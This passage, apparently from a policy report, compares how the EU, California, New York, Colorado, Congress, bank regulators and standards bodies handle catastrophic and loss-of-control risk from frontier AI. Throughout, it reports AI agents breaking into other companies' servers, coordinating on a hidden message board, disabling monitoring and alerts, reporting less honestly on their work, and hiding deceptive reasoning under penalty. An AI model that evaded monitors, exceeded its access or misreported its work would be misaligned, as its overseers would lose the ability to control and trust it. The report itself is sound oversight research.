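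Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

A fine can apply before anyone gets hurt, so it can help with the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, a control cost a $10 billion firm $50 million a year and saved it only $5 million in expected damages. An expected fine of more than $45 million a year would make the control worth buying. If the firm were certain to receive the maximum fine every year, its turnover would have to exceed $1.5 billion for the fine to be that large. If the chance of a fine were one in ten, its turnover would have to exceed $15 billion, which is high for a firm worth $10 billion. The power to take a model off the market may therefore deter some developers more than the fine.

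### Does the Act cover a model that nobody released?

The Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act covers hacking by AI agents. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into Hugging Face and three other firms. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the break-ins. On 6 December, the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

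The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the company can plausibly argue that the Act's duties didn't apply.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act could plausibly apply to models that never go on sale, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Code also requires firms to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law, and "development" could refer only to models that eventually go on sale.

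If the exclusion covers internal prototypes, the European list includes loss of control but does not apply to some of the models most likely to cause it. Whether the exclusion covers them also affects which incidents signatories must report. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so if the break-in qualified, the first report was due by 25 July.

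### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

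- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

So the legislature, not the firm, put loss of control on the list. But the word "material" gives firms some discretion, because the Act doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. The coding firm estimated a one in 10,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths. That many deaths is far above the severity threshold, but the firm might argue that the risk is too improbable to be material. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents, which is how a passive loss of control would probably happen.

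The Act's incident rules require a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The usual deadline is 15 days. The developer must also report a loss of control that involves no deception if it causes death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, leads to harm such as more than $1 billion of property damage. A break-in that only exposed some datasets might not have to be reported.

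### A duty to keep one's own promises

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but it does not have to adopt any particular one.

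A requirement to describe an approach is easy to meet. A developer could cover both topics by setting very high thresholds and writing that it will consider outside assessment when appropriate. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An analysis by the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that the maximum penalty had been reduced from $10 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine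 would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

It may also be hard to find out when a company has broken its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which should make tips somewhat more likely.

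### Does this reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to pause any test within 30 minutes of an unexplained security alert, and another promises to respond "appropriately". Both get an alert and let the test run for two days. The first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second can argue that two days seemed appropriate. Taken alone, the penalty clause therefore gives developers a reason to make vague commitments.

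In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this level required safeguards against a misaligned model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

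OpenAI may well have always meant the framework that way. But the ambiguity helped the company, and a clearly stated condition would have removed it.

There isn't much evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs before the law applied, and Anthropic gave a reason other than the law for dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework for regulators became more specific by adding tiers for loss of control, and it uses nearly the same harm threshold as SB 53.

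Vague promises also carry legal risk. A broad assurance that a company tests its models safely is hard to break, but a prosecutor can still call it misleading. California makes this kind of claim in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The claims rest on the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance rules (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

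Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the break-in. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

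Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misled user. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders that would change how the company works. Such orders could impose specific controls, which SB 53 lets each developer choose for itself.

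*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If a court agreed, other developers would find it harder to give similar behaviour the lowest likelihood score. But the suit came four months after the attack. General laws like these can usually punish a firm for leaving out a risk only after something has gone wrong.

### New York's RAISE Act

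New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The original bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a risk tolerance in law, although a loose one that courts would have had to interpret. The amended act drops the ban and largely follows SB 53, requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

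New York is stricter than California in a few ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Colorado's defence for firms with a management system

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closest to giving ISO/IEC 42001 legal force. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A firm that used such a system had to run a risk management programme, and the act named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as guides for judging whether the programme was reasonable.

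The act also gave a firm a legal defence if it both discovered and corrected its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, mainly requires firms to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. It drops the risk management programme and the defence that went with it.

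Neither version deals with catastrophic risk. The old defence would be a poor model for a law that did, because a firm can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while accepting a catastrophic risk based on a bad risk matrix. The defence also requires the firm to correct its violation first, which works for a biased hiring tool but is of little use after an irreversible disaster.

### Three proposals in Congress

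The United States has no federal law of this kind. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require risk management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

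Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals have appeared. Transformer, a news site about AI, compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

These proposals differ in how much they would let the firm decide. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so an official would in effect judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on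 how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Who makes each choice?

The table shows who decides on the list of risks, the tolerance and the controls under each regime, as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Which risks? | How much is acceptable? | Which controls? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, without the Code | Law gives a broad definition; firm fills it in | Firm, subject to challenge by the Commission | Law requires testing and cybersecurity; firm chooses the methods | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
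| EU Code of Practice | Code names four, including loss of control; firm must search for others | Firm, using measurable tiers set in advance | Code specifies many security measures; firm chooses most safety measures | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Law defines catastrophic risk, including evading control | Firm | Firm, which must then keep its promises | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, much as in California | Firm | Firm, which must then keep its promises | From January 2027 |
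| Colorado, 2024 act | Law: discrimination only | Law requires "reasonable care" | Firm, guided by NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, replacement | Law: automated decisions about people | No general limit | Law requires notices, explanations and human review | From January 2027 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Dangerous frontier models | No binding standard, but government could block a model | Mostly firm | Proposed |
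| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Government, through approval before release | Firm, subject to approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including unintended actions | Government could block models and limit capability growth | Shared, with government evaluators inside the firm | Discussion draft |

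## Would mandatory minimum controls close the gap?

Mandatory minimum controls would close part of the gap. Firms would have to adopt certain well-known safeguards even if their staff scored the risk as improbable. The hypothetical coding firm accepted the risk of losing control of its agent because of such a score. But a rule can only require safeguards that its drafters have thought of, and few safeguards against a deceptive model are understood well enough for a law to specify them in detail. In 2026 the case is strongest for requiring AI developers to report incidents, secure their model weights, contain and monitor models during tests, and give somebody the power to stop a run or a release.

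### A list, a tolerance or a control

A firm that sets its own scope chooses which risks to assess, how much risk to tolerate and which controls to use. A government can set minimum requirements for any of these. It can require every firm to assess certain risks, as European and Californian rules do for loss of control. It can also set the risk tolerance itself, or require particular controls whatever the firm's assessment concludes.

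| Minimum | Omission it can prevent | How a risk can still drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Required list of risks | Nobody at the firm considers the risk | The firm scores the risk low and accepts it |
| Tolerance set by the regulator | The firm's own limit ignores severity | The firm underestimates the risk and so appears to meet the limit |
| Mandatory controls | The firm leaves the risk untreated, or picks a control that can't affect it | The harm takes a route that the rule's authors overlooked |

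*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets the tolerance for catastrophic failures, rather than the manufacturers. The limit is less than one failure in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft. This limit was in force when Boeing designed the 737 MAX. But Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so it never had to show that the software met the limit for catastrophic failures.

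Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance for AI as well, through a democratic process. Because the severity of some harms is hard to quantify, they would let the tolerance be expressed as a scenario with a numerical probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only illustrative, but it would be a generous limit, since at that rate such damage would be more likely than not within seven years. A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each firm or to the whole industry. If each firm had a limit of 1% a year and ten firms reached it, the chance that at least one of them caused the harm would be almost 10%, assuming the risks were independent.

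A tolerance also determines how effective the controls have to be. Suppose a firm's agents try to enter forbidden servers 100 times a year, one unblocked attempt in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, and the regulator allows a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year. The firm's controls would have to stop 99% of the attempts. If the next model made 1,000 attempts a year, they would have to stop 99.9%. This calculation depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which nobody has measured. A firm that put it at one in 100,000 could meet the limit with its first model and no controls.

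### The coding firm under each minimum

The coding firm's staff estimated that losing control of the agent had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause 100,000 deaths. Company policy was to treat only risks with a probability above one in 1,000.

If the law required the firm to assess loss of control, staff would have to write the risk down and perhaps describe how it could happen. The firm could still give the risk the same score and accept it again. The main gain would be a written estimate that an outsider could dispute.

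Suppose the regulator also limited any risk of more than 10,000 deaths to one in a million a year. The firm's own estimate would be 100 times the limit, so it would have to make the agent safer or stop selling it. Or it could ask staff to reconsider the estimate. They might well revise it to one in two million, and there would be no data to check that against. German banks lowered their risk estimates when doing so saved them money, even though those estimates could be checked against far more data.

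With mandatory controls, the firm's probability estimate matters much less. A law might require every agent that runs code to work in a sandbox with access only to what its task needs, keep logs that the agent can't alter, and stop when an alert has no explanation. The firm would have to do this even if its staff put the probability at zero. Having an employee read the agent's own summaries once a week would no longer count as a control. The law could still miss something, such as the shared internal server through which agents coordinated before the Hugging Face break-in.

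### How the Basel output floor works

Bank regulators have already set a minimum to limit the effect of low risk estimates. Many people lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Basel III* (2017) by the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards. The Committee responded with an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, but it must also calculate them by a standard method. The figure it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard one, according to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*.

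If a bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of 40 and the standard method gives 100, the floor raises the bank's figure to 72.5. Its required capital, at 8% of that figure, rises from 3.2 to 5.8. A bank whose model gives 80 is above the floor and still needs 6.4.

The floor reduces the reward for a low estimate. Without it, a bank that lowered its figure from 80 to 40 would save 3.2 in capital. With the floor, it would save only 0.6, because cuts below 72.5 save nothing. Banks still have some reason to build good models, because they can save up to 27.5% of the standard requirement. In the preamble to its banking law, the European Union (2024) presents the floor as a limit on excessive reductions of this kind and notes that internal models produce lower requirements on average for the same loans.

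But the floor doesn't make an estimate accurate. At 72.5, the bank has too little capital if the right figure is 90 and too much if it is 40. The floor also applies to a bank's total, so a high estimate for one group of loans can offset a low estimate for another. Suppose the standard method gives 100 for each of two groups, which makes the floor 145. If a bank's model gave 30 for the first group and 120 for the second, its total would be 150 and the floor would have no effect.

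The floor can also distort a bank's choices. Once the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, another €100 loan to a company without a credit rating typically needs €5.80 of capital, whether the company is sound or shaky. The bank's own model might have required €2 for the sound company and €11 for the shaky one. The bank then has some reason to prefer the shaky company, as banks did under Basel I. Any minimum has a version of this problem, because a firm held at the minimum gains little from judging its risks more finely.

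The floor was in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, according to the Basel Committee. Many are still phasing it in. In the EU it stands at 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, so the bank in the example would need 4.4 of capital there today instead of 5.8. Eurofi (2026), a European forum on financial regulation, reports that Britain will introduce its new Basel rules in January 2027, two years later than first planned. American regulators were still preparing to finalise theirs on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

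Governments may also lower the floor for every bank at once, although a bank can't lower it by editing its own model. European officials are considering changes, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that making the current transitional relief permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033.

An AI regulator would struggle to copy this directly, because it has no standard method for calculating the risk of losing control of a model. An AI equivalent would need to be based on things an inspector can observe, such as which systems an agent can reach, what it may do without approval, and how bad the damage could be.

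### Security baselines that ignore probability

American rules for government computer systems already work roughly this way. A federal agency first rates each system low, moderate or high according to how much harm a security failure could do. High means the effect could be severe or catastrophic. The rating doesn't depend on how likely the failure is, so an agency can't avoid the stricter requirements for a high rating by estimating that a failure is unlikely.

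Each rating has a baseline set of controls from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53. In the catalogue's fifth revision, the low baseline has 149 controls and control enhancements, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370. An agency can "tailor" its baseline. For example, it might drop a control on wireless networks for a system that has no wireless network, or replace a control it can't use with one that gives similar protection. But it has to record its reasons, and the senior official who answers for the system's risk has to approve the plan.

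FedRAMP, a federal programme, applies similar baselines to companies that sell cloud services to the government. An independent assessor tests the controls, and a federal official decides whether to authorise the service. A company that wants to leave out a control therefore has to persuade someone who doesn't share in its profits. The official isn't entirely neutral, since the agency presumably wants the service, but this is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a firm accept its own reasons for leaving out a control.

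Under such a scheme, the coding firm's agent would get the high rating because 100,000 people could die, regardless of the estimate of one in 10,000. But NIST wrote the catalogue mainly to protect information from attackers and failures, not to deal with a model that misleads its operator. Several of the controls would still help when the user is an AI agent, such as limits on each user's access, protection of logs from alteration, and procedures for handling incidents.

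Verifying mandatory minimum controls can be slow. FedRAMP authorisation has often taken a year or more, and in 2025 the programme began testing a faster route that relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents.

### AIUC-1 and STAR for AI

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents. It is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 because many of its requirements are mandatory for certification. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, these include all seven requirements on data and privacy. The compliance software company Aguardic lists four mandatory requirements on reliability. Under two of them, a firm seeking certification must restrict unsafe "tool calls" (actions an agent takes through other software) and have a third party test whether the restriction works.

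This comes close to a control against power-seeking behaviour. A coding agent that can't call the tools needed to reach another company's servers will find it harder to break into them. Testing the restriction matters as much as imposing it, because OpenAI also believed its agents were isolated. BSI, the British standards body that sells one of the required audits, says certification combines adversarial testing with a review of the firm's controls. By contrast, an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 can consist mainly of checking records and procedures.

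AIUC-1 offers less protection against catastrophes. Its section on harm to society has two mandatory requirements, one on AI-enabled cyberattacks and one on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Both mainly address people who misuse an agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes them as requirements to implement or document safeguards. If documentation is enough, a firm could comply without making its agent any safer.

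The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, presents AIUC-1 as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, because older governance frameworks came before agents were a common business concern. It also runs its own scheme, STAR for AI, in which a company answers a questionnaire based on 243 control objectives and publishes the answers in an open registry. At a higher level, the company also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Customers can see from the published answers which controls a company lacks, which is often impossible with a Statement of Applicability. However, at the entry level, a company can lack a control and still be listed.

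| Scheme | Can a firm leave out a listed control? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if its own risk assessment shows no need | An accredited certifier |
| STAR for AI, entry level | Yes, but customers can see the answer | Mainly the firm itself |
| AIUC-1 | No, if the control is mandatory for that agent | Auditors that AIUC itself accredits |
| FedRAMP | Only with approval | An independent assessor and a federal official |

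Insurers could turn a private standard into something close to a legal minimum. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers recognise certain standards when deciding whom to cover, and possibly refuse firms that don't meet them. The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, so his employer would benefit if insurers adopted AIUC-1.

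An insurer has good reason to require controls against losses it would have to pay for. But Trout and colleagues think that insuring against loss of control and other society-wide disasters will need purpose-built arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers, catastrophe bonds and government backing. If ordinary policies excluded such disasters, insurers would have little reason to require controls that helped only against them.

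### Which controls are ready in 2026?

A law can reasonably require a control if there is some evidence that it works and an inspector can tell whether a firm has it. Five possible controls against deceptive and power-seeking behaviour meet this standard fairly well, though each needs careful wording.

Incident reporting has unusually broad support. Trout and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure of severe AI incidents and creating a voluntary, anonymous database like the one American aviation uses. Coglianese and Crum, who oppose fixed rules as the main approach to AI, see value in a mandatory central reporting system that would let firms and regulators follow up leads. In OpenAI's case, an internal team knew by 26 May that agents had a message board and forbidden internet access. With a 15-day reporting deadline, a regulator would have heard by 10 June, four weeks before agents began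 building the new board that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

The regulator might have done nothing. It also might not have received a report, because existing reporting rules often depend on how much harm an incident caused. A better rule would require reports of events such as an agent leaving its sandbox, altering a log or switching off a monitor, regardless of harm. But a reporting rule alone could reward firms for not monitoring their agents, because they would have nothing to report.

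The security of model weights is the best understood candidate. Encryption, access limits and background checks are ordinary practice in other industries, and companies already make more specific promises about theft than about any other danger. Some of the same measures would slow down a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and outgoing traffic were limited to 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take more than nine days, giving staff time to notice. But weight security doesn't stop an agent from doing damage from inside the company's own computers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to move their weights.

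That attack also shows how a limit on internal use could fail. A simple rule would forbid a company to use a new model internally before assessing it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI could have followed this rule and still had the same accident, because the agents were taking part in an assessment at the time. The rule would have to cover the assessment too. A company could first run a new model in an isolated, monitored environment, then give a few staff limited access, and extend access to the rest of the company only after further checks.

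Fair evidence supports monitoring agents during tests. OpenAI's existing automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions if anyone had applied it to those runs. Agents must be unable to interfere with the system that monitors them, since OpenAI later disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the monitored work in the case of OpenAI's new system, so a law should probably let firms monitor less closely where an agent has no access to anything important.

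Authority to halt a run or a release is easy to establish. Since 2013, American offshore operators have had to give everyone on an installation the right to stop work that poses an imminent danger, even though the rules otherwise leave most decisions to the operator. There is little direct evidence about how many accidents this prevents. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an AI company can use such authority. But having the authority may not be enough, since OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the security alert of 27 June. A rule would do more good if it made stopping the default, as OpenAI's later policy of pausing after 30 minutes without an explanation does.

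The evidence is most mixed for requiring firms to run certain categories of test. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than its predecessor, but models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. A law could therefore require firms to test for honest reporting, unauthorised access, deliberate underperformance and interference with oversight, without prescribing the tests. It could also require open-ended searches for dangers that aren't on any list. Campos and colleagues propose that both the firm and outsiders carry these out. A bad result should lead to extra controls, but a good result shouldn't exempt a firm from the minimum controls, because the model may have deceived its testers.

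| Control | What a law could fix | What the firm could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Trigger events and deadline | How to investigate |
| Security for weights | Minimum protection and outside testing | Technology |
| Limits on internal use | Isolation and monitoring from the first test | How to widen access later |
| Authority to halt | A named person, and a pause when an alert has no explanation | How staff handle alerts |
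| Test categories | Behaviours to test for | Test methods |

Other ideas aren't ready to be mandatory. Anthropic's method of suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness looks useful, but researchers don't yet know how reliably it works on other models. A law also shouldn't require any particular way of training a model to be honest. A fixed pass mark on an honesty test wouldn't work well either, because the model may identify which answer the test rewards.

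### Objections and replies

Rules go out of date quickly, especially for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If a law took two years to pass and the trend continued, agents could by then handle tasks 64 times as long. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mostly address narrower systems and predate today's frontier models. They also see no stable scientific consensus on which to base new standards.

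This is a strong argument against putting technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a function. A law requiring that somebody be able to stop a dangerous run would have made sense in 2023 and still does. Legislators can put the function into law and let a regulator update the details. Private standards can change even faster. AIUC-1, for example, merged or retired two of its requirements in early 2026. But a company with a financial interest decides which requirements to retire.

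A second worry is that firms will do the minimum and stop. Coglianese and Crum fear that people will think of AI rules like roadside barriers, which protect drivers without any further human effort. Banks similarly gain nothing from better estimates below the output floor. So a minimum should add to the duty to look for risks, not replace it. Still, most AI companies commit to so little against loss of control in their frameworks that even a modest minimum would require more, though some may already do more than they commit to.

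A poor control may be worse than none if people trust it. Experiments at OpenAI and an accident at Google showed that penalising a model for writing about deception in its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving without mentioning it. If a government had required this penalty in 2024, when the rule would still have sounded sensible, every developer might have reported a sharp fall in deceptive reasoning by 2025. But the law would have damaged one of the few ways every developer had of catching a deceptive model.

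Regulators can reduce this danger by mandating only controls that somebody can test by trying to defeat them. An inspector can stage a breach and check whether the alarm goes off and the run stops. Testing whether a model is honest when nobody is looking is much harder. A law could also make each technical requirement expire on a set date unless the regulator renews it, and state that compliance doesn't prove a model safe.

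Mandatory controls would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. Controls costing $20 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a firm with $100 million in sales, but only 0.04% at a firm with $50 billion. The usual solution is to exempt firms below a threshold. At California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the controls would take 4%. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so rules for a few large developers would cover most of the market. But a small firm could one day train a dangerous model cheaply, and a revenue threshold would exempt it. A threshold based on what the model can do and reach would track the danger more closely but be harder to measure.

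### Applying every control unless an outsider agrees

Under a stricter version of the Statement of Applicability, the firm would write much the same document as now, but every control on a list would apply unless the firm persuaded an outsider that it shouldn't.

The outsider who judges a company's reasons for departing from a control must be able to refuse approval. Companies listed in Britain may depart from the corporate governance code if they explain why to shareholders, and the regulator has complained more than once about weak explanations. Dissatisfied shareholders can vote or sell their shares, but they can't make the company follow the code. A federal official, however, can withhold authorisation from a cloud company that gives weak reasons.

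The rule would also need to specify which reasons justify leaving out a risk. Campos and colleagues propose a demanding test: scientists must agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the firm must document its justification. Cohere left out autonomy and self-replication because research on them was immature. Under this test, both would stay in, because immature research means that scientists don't yet agree.

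A similar test could work for controls, with exceptions based on facts about the product. If the coding firm rents its model from a larger developer, it has no weights to protect and could fairly ask to omit weight security. It could also substitute one control for another, such as having a person approve every command instead of using automated monitoring, if it showed that the substitute works at least as well. It could not justify an exception by arguing that a catastrophe is improbable, because that estimate would rest on no data and neither the firm nor the outsider could check it.

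Requiring firms to get approval before excluding a listed control would remove much of the advantage they gain from a low risk estimate, but only for controls on the list. It would also create work for whoever reviews the requests. If 15 frontier developers each released four models a year and asked for five exclusions per model, a small expert office could probably handle the resulting 300 requests a year. If 5,000 firms that only use such models each asked for five, the office would receive 25,000 requests and would soon be approving them with standard text instead of examining each one.

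## Can outside review correct a firm's choice of scope?

An outside reviewer can correct a firm's choice of scope by looking for risks missing from the firm's list, but the firm doesn't have to act on the findings unless the reviewer can block something the firm wants. Auditors the firm hires are badly placed to do this. Independent evaluators have found gaps in AI developers' safety arguments, but they usually can't stop a release.

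The reviewers in the table all let the firm make the first choice of risks, tolerance and controls.

| Reviewer | What they see | Who pays them | What they can block | Procedure or substance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Records and staff that the firm makes available | The firm | A certificate | Mostly procedure |
| Government evaluator | Models and documents, by agreement or under a legal power | Taxpayers | Usually nothing; in the EU, access to the market | Substance, mainly the model's behaviour |
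| Regulator who approves a safety case | The firm's full argument and evidence | Taxpayers, or fees that all firms must pay | The activity itself | Substance |
| Insurer | What the firm discloses, plus any tests the insurer demands | The firm, through premiums | Insurance cover, and the activity too if cover is compulsory | Whatever affects the likely claims |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, as firms do with ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000,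 so auditors probably often skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
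- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but when engineers repeated the measurements, only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced the share of false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

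The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted.

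Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules.

### Would independent auditors notice a missing risk?

The state had told Gujarat's auditors which pollutants to measure, so the experiment shows how to get auditors to report honestly on a fixed list. An AI auditor would also have to notice when a firm had defined its scope too narrowly. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove one reason to keep quiet about a missing risk, but it wouldn't help them identify that risk.

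A regulator could test whether auditors look for omissions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an inspector's employer randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could agree with a developer to remove a known risk from the file before an audit, and pay a bonus to auditors who ask about it. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder to copy from Gujarat, which had several dozen audit firms. If only two or three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, each developer will keep getting the same ones.

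### What a safety case must show about loss of control

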